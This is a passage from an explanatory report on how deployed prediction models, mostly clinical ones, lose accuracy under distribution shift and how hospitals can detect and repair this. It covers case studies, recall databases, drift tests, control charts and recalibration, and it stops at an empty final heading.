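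Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend. At Tufts, simulated muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because an early false alarm silences a later, correct one. If they are right, a setting that each hospital chooses can undo most of the model's benefit, and testing the model alone won't reveal the problem.

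TechTarget also reports that a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a good reason not to apply the figure to the new model, but the figure is still relevant because many organisations kept using the original. In August 2025, three years after the replacement came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, compared with 95 using the new one.

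### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

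The model could use an image's source as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, and a neural network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. One clue was the small metal marker that radiographers place in the picture to show left and right. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs looked like, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

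About 91% of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, and 80% of the healthy images were from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore orders a random pair of one case and one healthy image correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place, and a coin flip gets half of those right, which brings the total to about 0.86.

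When tested separately within each hospital, the pooled model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Compared with those figures, its 0.815 at Indiana is not a loss. The model did about as well at the new hospital as it did within the original two, and the 0.931 was inflated. A provider could have found this without testing at a new hospital, by reporting results for each original hospital separately.

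Models trained at a single hospital give a cleaner estimate of the loss caused by moving. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. But a model trained on NIH images scored only 0.750 on them, so more than half of the drop seems to occur because the NIH images are harder for any model, or their labels are noisier. The move itself then accounts for a loss of about 0.03, much less than the headline comparison suggests.

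### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had passed a test on images from Thai patients before clinics in Thailand began to use it. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran it on 25,326 stored images from the country's national screening programme (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019). It caught 97% of cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was only slightly lower. However, all of those images were good enough to grade.

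Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, then studied the system in use at 11 clinics. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken, where pupils stay small and pictures come out dim. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. That is the same share as in the Indian screening programme described in the previous section, so it may be fairly typical of such clinics.

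Under the study's rules, a patient whose image the system could not grade had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated because they could often read an image that the system had rejected. They spent time retaking photographs, and some advised patients against joining the study to spare them the trip. Slow internet connections added to the delays, since each image had to be uploaded while patients waited in line.

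An AUROC would not reflect any of this. Rejecting blurred images was arguably correct, since a version that graded them anyway would have rejected fewer images but made more mistakes. The team later fixed part of the problem without changing the model, by changing the rules so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images. So the difficulties in the clinics did not mean that the model worked poorly on Thai patients' eyes. About 31% of patients were still referred, some for disease and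 others for ungradable images or poor eyesight.

### Members of the public as users

Sometimes the change is in who uses the system. In the Oxford-led trial *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

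| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

People with a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. The models' misjudging what they were told can explain only part of this, because the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. So, very roughly, 25 of the 60 points were lost before a model mentioned a relevant condition, and the other 35 were lost between that mention and the participant's answer.

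These two losses have different causes. The first comes partly from a shift in inputs. A doctor's written case includes the details that matter, while a worried person may leave out the stiff neck. Training on realistic conversations could help with that, as could a model that asks better questions. The second comes from the interaction between the user and the model. The model gave the right answer, often among several wrong ones, and the user didn't pick it. Reweighting or recalibration of the kind described earlier would not address this, because the model's output was already adequate.

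In one pair of conversations, two people described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and got opposite advice, so small differences in wording also mattered. Participants were acting out a scenario instead of describing their own pain, which could have made them less careful or less panicked than real patients.

All three models date from 2024, and these percentages should not be applied to current models, which are much more capable. Better scores on written cases would not prove that the gap had closed, because the older models already scored near the maximum for naming conditions and this did not help their users. A developer would have to repeat the trial with people to find out whether it had closed.

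### What a local test would have caught

Michigan would have found that Epic's original sepsis model ranked patients poorly if it had run the model for a few weeks without showing clinicians the predictions. With 100 sepsis cases, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06 around an AUROC of 0.63, which is enough to rule out Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. Michigan had about eight cases a day, so it could have collected 100 in two weeks. Agreeing on what counted as sepsis and which predictions to score would have been harder, and the wrong choice would have produced a misleadingly high AUROC of 0.87.

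Small sites have less statistical power to detect performance loss. The Indiana X-rays included only about 40 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model's AUROC there was about 0.75 to 0.89. A hospital with so few cases could detect a large drop in performance but not a moderate one.

A test on stored images had already missed the problem in the Thai clinics. If the team had kept and counted the ungradable images, it would have expected some rejections, though perhaps not as many as the clinics' lighting caused. Someone had to try the whole procedure in a clinic to discover the slow uploads and the nurses' reluctance to send patients on long trips. The language models would similarly have passed any local test that used written cases, however carefully a health service had matched those cases to its own population.

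A local test of accuracy can also underestimate a model's benefit. MetroHealth first validated Epic's original sepsis model on its own patients, then randomised emergency patients to usual care or to care in which staff could see the warnings. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic employee reports that patients received antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff could see the warnings. The trial ended early because the results looked good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit. It also tested the alert together with a new routine for pharmacists and physicians, so a hospital that installed only the software might not get the same result.

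## Case reports, recalls and incident databases

Case reports and incident databases record failures that somebody noticed, whereas the studies so far set out to measure a system. They can therefore reveal problems nobody had planned to test for, but they over-represent failures that are sudden, expensive or annoying.

### Sepsis alerts and bank models in the pandemic

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020, after COVID-19 had changed its mix of patients. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the pandemic had also altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift.

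Nurses were the first to notice the problem, because they were getting too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan, and compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it. The number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

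Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 400 extra alerts a day. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

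Neither paper reports the model's accuracy before and after the change. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites the Michigan case as evidence that sepsis models became dramatically worse, but the published figures show only that the alert became a much heavier burden on staff. The hospital found out because nurses complained about the extra alerts. They would have been much less likely to notice if the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases.

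Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) surveyed 26 British banks in August 2020 for *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. About 35% of them (nine banks) said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. The 26 banks held about 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

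Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was a rise in unemployment and in mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers pause payments. Banks also had to recalibrate traditional models, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. Forbearance can also distort the outcome labels. A borrower who has lost their job but has permission to stop paying may not count as in default, so a model that correctly predicted financial trouble could appear wrong.

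The survey recorded only whether effects were small or large, so it can't show how much accuracy the banks lost or how quickly they noticed. A bank that hadn't checked its models would have had no loss to report. Bholat and colleagues also warn that models bought from outside suppliers can be harder for a bank to monitor, and that if many banks use the same one, it could create a risk to the whole financial system.

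### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates failed twice, first too low and later too high. In spring 2009 it underestimated the first wave of swine flu, which arrived outside the usual season and probably changed what people searched for. Official figures on doctor visits came out only a week or two later, so the error was easy to see, and Google revised the model that autumn.

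The revised model then began to overestimate flu. David Lazer and colleagues found in a 2014 *Science* paper that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. *Nature* reported the problem in February 2013, about 18 months after that period began.

Lazer and colleagues attributed part of this second failure to poor design. Google had searched through 50 million terms for ones that matched just 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. They also suspected changes to Google's search engine, which had started to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses and could have led people without flu to search for flu terms. If so, one part of the company caused a distribution shift in the data that another part relied on. Outsiders couldn't confirm this because Google had not published the search terms.

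A simple projection from official figures a few weeks old would have been more accurate than Google's estimates, so routinely comparing the two could have exposed the problem much sooner. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Zillow's home purchases

In 2018 the US property website Zillow began buying houses to repair and resell. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast what each house would sell for several months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million. In November it announced that it was closing its home-buying business.

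House prices had been rising unusually fast, and growth slowed that summer. If a model predicts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month for four months and they rise by only 0.5% a month, it overvalues a house by about 4%, which can easily wipe out the profit on a resale. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

Changing conditions explain only part of Zillow's loss. Its size also depended on how many houses Zillow bought, which was a business decision. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had deliberately raised its offers to buy more homes. Zillow also lacked the workers to repair them quickly, so it held them for longer and was more exposed to changes in price. Its main rival, Opendoor, kept buying in the same market. Zillow's published accounts don't divide the $304 million loss among these causes, so they don't show how much of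 it was due to distribution shift. Zillow found the problem within months because every resale showed whether a forecast had been right.

### Risk scores after bail reform

Many US courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article, John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued that scores based on old records would overstate these risks after bail reform, producing what they called "zombie predictions". Reforms often come with support such as text reminders, so defendants with the same history may be more likely to appear in court than before, which is a concept shift.

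This effect could be substantial. In a New York City experiment that Fishbane, Ouss and Shah published in 2020, text reminders reduced missed court dates by 21% among people summoned for minor offences. If reminders worked equally well for a group with a 20% predicted risk of missing court, about 16% would actually miss it.

But reform can also make scores underestimate risk. Old records show outcomes only for people whom judges released. If judges start releasing people they would previously have detained, some of them may be riskier than their scores suggest, for reasons the records don't capture. Some scores also have a design problem that predates any reform, because they put someone who missed the bus to court in the same category as someone who fled the state.

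Koepke and Robinson identified the problem by reasoning about the reforms and did not measure a score's calibration before and after one. Their article gives courts good reason to check their scores, but it doesn't show how far off any particular score was or how long the error lasted.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Databases cover many more systems than individual case reports do, but in less detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of AI-enabled medical devices and of device recalls. A recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it, so a recalled device may stay in use after a software fix. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched these lists against each other in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, as did Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial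 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43% of 182 recalls came within 12 months | Median of 458 days |
| Link to missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Most of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require prospective testing on people. Lee and colleagues found that early recalls were about twice as common for AI devices as for all 510(k) devices.

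In Lee and colleagues' data, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. This falling rate suggests that many of the faults were there from the start or appeared as soon as hospitals began using the device. If gradual drift were the main cause, recalls should become more common as devices age. The falling rate doesn't rule out drift, however, because manufacturers may watch new products more closely than old ones.

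The link between clinical evidence and recalls is weaker than it appears in the table. The raw figures differ threefold, but the gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

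Lee and colleagues' estimate is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. But companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways. A study before release could show that a model doesn't suit real patients, but not that conditions will change three years later.

Many recalls have little to do with the model. Ren and colleagues report recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that their products have more users who might find a fault.

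*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls of AI devices by official cause. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. None of the categories is for drift. The closest is probably "software in the use environment", which included 93 recalls of non-AI devices but none of AI devices. The absence of AI recalls there is not good evidence that drift never leads to recalls, because a manufacturer could easily record a model that no longer suits its patients as a software design problem.

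A provider may also fix a gradual loss of performance without a recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would not include a retrained model released as an ordinary update. The share of devices recalled, 5% or 6%, therefore doesn't measure the share that lost performance. It includes faults unrelated to the model and misses losses that nobody noticed or that a provider fixed without a recall.

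### Why gradual losses go unreported

The FDA also collects reports of individual incidents in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Of these, 91% were malfunctions, 9% were injuries and two were deaths. Both deaths were reported as unrelated to the device.

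Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to only 82%. A product may have many reports because it has more users or a manufacturer that reports more diligently, so a high count doesn't mean that the product is bad. Some reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips.

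The rules make gradual losses hard to report. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. But a risk model can be badly wrong without any single prediction looking like a malfunction. When the kidney model predicted twice the true risk for every patient, 80 of the 100 patients in its highest-risk group avoided an injury, instead of the predicted 60. To a nurse, any one of those 80 would look like an at-risk patient who was lucky. The error shows only when someone compares predictions with outcomes across the whole group.

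Clinicians who find a tool unhelpful may just ignore it. Babic and colleagues point out that these clinicians are unlikely to report this as a malfunction, and that the manufacturer is unlikely to file a report either.

Even when someone files a report, it often lacks the details needed to recognise a shift. All 943 reports left out where the event took place, and 32% left out when. An investigator can't link a cluster of errors to a new scanner or a change in laboratory codes without knowing where and when the errors occurred.

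The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) proposes adding fields to incident forms for differences between a model's training data and the patients it serves. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers submit quarterly updates when training data or conditions of use change significantly. The new fields would help only if someone had already noticed a difference, whereas regular updates could prompt manufacturers to look for one. Neither change would cover every system, because US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The hospital association wants such software to stay exempt from monitoring standards.

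Reports can point to a possible problem after a sudden change. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the three years or so before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people have been injured.

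That is roughly nine times as many reports per year, but the number of operations may also have increased, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injuries. Even if it did, this would be a product getting worse after an update, rather than an unchanged model being used in new conditions. The reports justify an investigation, but they can't establish whether the AI was at fault or how often it fails.

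### ECRI's call for reports and its FDA contract

On August 25, 2026, ECRI (2026), a US non-profit that tests medical devices, asked hospitals and clinicians to report errors and near misses involving AI. Its reporting network, which dates from 1972, now accepts reports of wrong outputs even if staff caught them before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the person who sent it what it found. By November, ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

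ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how often AI makes mistakes. A manager counts once whether the hospital's AI makes a thousand predictions a year or a million. Perhaps more telling, 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong or misleading output.

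More reports will not show how often failures occur, but a planned system for tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals might. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build it. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals, publish the results on online dashboards and test some devices in its own laboratory.

ECRI's data collection could reveal losses that incident reports miss, if hospitals supply outcome labels as well as counts of predictions. ECRI has not yet published the measures it will use. Hospitals that volunteer may also maintain their AI better than most. Recruitment runs until March 2027, and if the 12 months of data collection start only after that, the data will not be complete until spring 2028.

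## Tests of monitoring, recalibration and retraining

A provider may tell hospitals to check a system every quarter and retrain it every year. This schedule can help patients only if the checks detect losses in performance and the retraining reverses them. Most of the evidence on both comes from simulations and replays of stored data, in which nobody had to staff the checks or decide how to respond to an alarm.

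A hospital can test whether new inputs differ from old ones, estimate performance without outcome labels, chart a system's predictions over time, or wait for outcomes and compare them with the predictions. Only the last method measures performance directly, but it is also the slowest.

### Testing for changes in the inputs

An input-drift test compares a recent batch of records with a reference batch, usually the one used to validate the model. It estimates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if nothing had changed. For a single number, such as a blood result, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. Images have too many pixels to test this way, so a hospital can instead test the model's outputs, or use a neural network to condense each image into a short list of numbers, called features,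 and test those.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, assembled batches of images with known shifts and counted how often each test detected them. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women. On mammograms, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners in batches of 250 examinations, while almost all the feature tests detected at least 80%. Feature tests were worse at detecting changes in how common a disease was. One of them missed a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% about a third of the time, even with 1,000 X-rays. Using both kinds of test together worked best.

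*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, an earlier comparison using eye images, ranked output tests above feature tests, so the best test may depend on the kind of image. The paper also warns against relying on recorded attributes, such as patients' ages, because the attributes that affect performance often go unrecorded.

These detection rates measure how often the tests detect a shift, whether or not performance falls. If a hospital starts to see more women and the model's outputs barely change, the model may be working as well as before. If it is, a more sensitive test would only create extra work for whoever investigates the alarm.

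The largest hospital study of the subject includes both harmless and harmful changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build and monitor a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The researchers detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. They did detect shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A maintenance calendar would probably have included the new troponin test, but a gradual change in doctors' ordering habits would have been easy to overlook.

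Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years revealed no detectable shift, but a two-week moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. A hospital that tested its inputs only once a year could therefore have missed it.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Input drift is only weakly correlated with performance loss, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), although engineers often treat drift as a warning that performance has fallen. The paper cites earlier studies for this claim and does not measure the correlation itself, but its experiments help explain why the correlation might be weak.

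One study used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave. If a software fault stops the system from matching customers to their listening records, recorded listening also falls, but customers are no more likely to leave. The inputs look similar in both cases, but the effects on the model differ.

Methods for estimating performance without labels have to assume either that the mix of customers has changed or that the same customers are being recorded differently. Importance weighting, described in the theory section, makes the first assumption. Optimal transport makes the second, so it pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's outcome. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's actual F1 score.

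| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set listening to zero for half of customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gave excellent estimates when its assumption held, but when that assumption failed, it did worse than simply assuming that nothing had changed. When both changes occurred at once, neither method did better than assuming no change.

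Leest and colleagues developed a method that estimates a model's performance by reproducing recorded faults on old, labelled data and then reweighting the customers. In tests on the streaming data with missing values, its estimates of accuracy were off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for importance weighting and 13 for assuming no change. These tests assumed that engineers had already identified each fault correctly. In a separate twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the previous week. A company that relied on the estimate would have learned of the fall only when outcomes arrived 37 days later.

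The same illustration shows that large changes in the data are not always the important ones. In week 6, a fault removed profile information for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. The most helpful repair would have been to correct an error in how the system coded payment methods.

### Control charts

A control chart adds up small pieces of evidence over time, so that a hospital doesn't have to wait for a complete batch. A common type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a doubling of the odds of kidney injury, for instance, a hospital can update a score after each patient:

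Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ),

where W is ln[2 / (1 + p)] if the patient has an injury and −ln(1 + p) if not, and p is the expected risk. With an expected risk of 10%, each injury adds 0.60 to the score and each patient without one subtracts about 0.10. If 10% of patients really do have an injury, the score keeps drifting back to zero. If the odds have doubled, so that 18% have one, it climbs by about 0.03 per patient on average.

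With the alarm set at a score of 5, the chart would take roughly 140 patients on average to signal a doubling of the odds, and would give a false alarm once in several thousand patients. If the odds rose by only 30%, the score would still tend to fall back to zero, so an alarm would take several times as long. Whoever sets up the chart therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters.

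Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried charts of this kind on two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They ran 1,462 stored X-rays from two British hospital groups through the products. The charts tracked the products' findings instead of patients' outcomes, and compared those findings with the ones expected for each patient's age and sex. Most charts stayed within their limits, but four signalled a change. For example, one product began to report fewer calcified aortas than expected.

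It isn't clear what these four signals mean. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers charted many findings in both directions without correcting for the number of charts. They also had no confirmed diagnoses, so a signal could reflect a change in the product, a change in the patients or chance.

FAMOS also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one site as unusual. The threshold was roughly the 90th percentile of those X-rays' own scores, so it was bound to flag nearly a tenth of them. Most of the flagged images had quality problems, such as poor positioning, but judging how well the test detected such problems would require the same count for unflagged images.

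A third part of the experiment tracked how often clinicians agreed with the products. At one site, the fitted agreement rate rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions. The rise might mean that clinicians had stopped checking the output carefully, or had learned when to trust it.

Luis and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study, and they showed that such software can run inside a hospital and update a dashboard within seconds. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, so most of the data they needed from the second site was gone by the time they tried to extract it. A simulation might easily have left out this ordinary problem.

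### How many patients a check needs

Suppose a provider reports a sensitivity of 0.80, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has fallen to 0.70, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of patients with the outcome that it needs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 137.

If 2% of patients have the outcome, the hospital has to follow about 137 / 0.02 = 6,850 patients. The hospital has to include patients the system didn't flag, because sensitivity depends on the cases it missed.

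A hospital with 20,000 such patients a year would have enough cases in about four months, but a small clinic with 2,000 would need almost three and a half years. After one year the clinic would have about 40 cases, enough to detect a fall in sensitivity to about 0.61 with the same reliability, but not a fall to 0.70. So an instruction to check sensitivity every year would usually give the clinic an uninformative result.

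Ten such clinics could pool their data and reach 137 cases in four months. Pooling works well for detecting a loss that affects all of them, such as one caused by a faulty update. But if sensitivity fell by ten points at only one clinic, the pooled figure would fall by about one point, which would go unnoticed.

Checking more often does not make up for a shortage of cases, and it raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests a separate batch every quarter at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even when nothing is wrong. Control charts let the hospital set the false alarm rate for continuous checking, but they don't increase the number of cases available.

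Some losses are much easier to find. The kidney model in the first section predicted twice as many injuries as occurred. A similar calculation suggests that a hospital could detect that error with about 170 patients by comparing the total number of predicted injuries with the actual total. A small clinic may do better to start with this comparison than with sensitivity, because it uses every patient's prediction. However, the comparison would not detect a model that had begun to rank patients badly but still predicted the right total.

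### When treatment changes the outcomes

Even with enough patients, the comparison can be misleading if staff act on the alerts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated an unchanged model whose alerts led clinicians to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and its positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might scrap a model that was preventing harm.

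One solution, described in the theory section, is to withhold some predictions at random. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once alerts have become part of normal care. They propose estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back.

In the earlier example, 100 flagged patients have a 40% risk of kidney injury and 900 others have a 5% risk. Treatment halves the flagged patients' risk, so 20 of them have an injury, along with 45 of the others. The measured sensitivity is 20 / 65, or 31%, and the positive predictive value is 20%. If the hospital knows that treatment prevented 20 injuries, it can correct the sensitivity to 40 / 85, or 47%, and the positive predictive value to 40%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who have no injury, is 95% with or without the correction, because the alerts did not change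 how staff treated those patients.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Overestimating it would make a failing model look sound. If the hospital believed that treatment had prevented 30 injuries, for example, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 50%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records is hard because doctors treat sicker patients more often, and the hospital has to account for every reason they had for treating one patient and not another. The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that staff respond only to alerts, so it would not suit a sepsis model that updates its score several times an hour.

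A simpler check is to count injuries among unflagged patients. If these injuries become more common, effective treatment of flagged patients can't be the reason. The hospital would still have to work out whether the model had become worse or the patients had become sicker.

### Choosing a repair

Recalibration is usually the easiest repair. Its simplest form shifts every predicted risk by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the hospital has to estimate only one number.

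Even a single correction factor can be hard to estimate from a small clinic's data. If a model predicts 20 injuries and 10 occur, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of actual to predicted injuries runs from about 0.24 to 0.92. Halving every predicted risk would match the observed total, but the right correction could plausibly be a cut of anywhere from about 8% to 76%.

Retraining can restore ranking as well as calibration, but it needs many more cases than recalibration and produces a new model that someone has to test. Withdrawing a system requires no outcome data and takes effect immediately, as when Michigan switched off its sepsis alert, but patients lose whatever benefit the system still provided. A temporary pause is attractive when a hospital knows conditions have changed abruptly but doesn't yet have the outcome data to repair the model.

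In a 2017 study of kidney injury models at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University found that over nine years the models still ranked patients by risk about as well, but increasingly overstated that risk. Recalibration can correct this kind of error. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019) presents the group's test for picking the simplest update likely to predict about as well as a more complex one.

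In simulations, their test generally recommended

- no update if nothing had changed,
- no update or a modest recalibration if the mix of patients had changed,
- a correction to the average risk if the outcome had become more or less common, and
- refitting the model if the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

The updates the test recommended gave calibration similar to or better than that of more complex updates, so refitting a model every time is often unnecessary. On real hospital admissions, however, the test sometimes recommended too simple an update when there was little new data, a problem that small clinics would face most often.

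Davis and colleagues' test needs outcome labels, but Roschewitz and colleagues tried to identify the kind of shift without them. Their method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match it, and tests for a difference again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the shift to prevalence alone. With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, it correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. The method doesn't include concept shift among its categories, so it can't identify a change in patients' risks caused by a new treatment.

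They warn that correcting for prevalence when the mix of patients, not the prevalence, has changed may severely damage calibration. They did not test this, but it follows from the arithmetic in the theory section, where the wrong correction gave an estimate of 7% for a true risk of 30%. A hospital that can't tell which kind of shift has occurred may do less harm by waiting for outcomes than by correcting immediately.

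Researchers often skip recalibration. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reviewed 53 papers that used a selection of medical image datasets and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

In Toronto, the best way to retrain the model depended on the hospital. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 on average. A model trained only on data from community hospitals did slightly better at those hospitals, but fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community hospital data made the model worse at academic hospitals. A provider that retrains one shared model for all its customers could therefore improve performance for some and reduce it for others.

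### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

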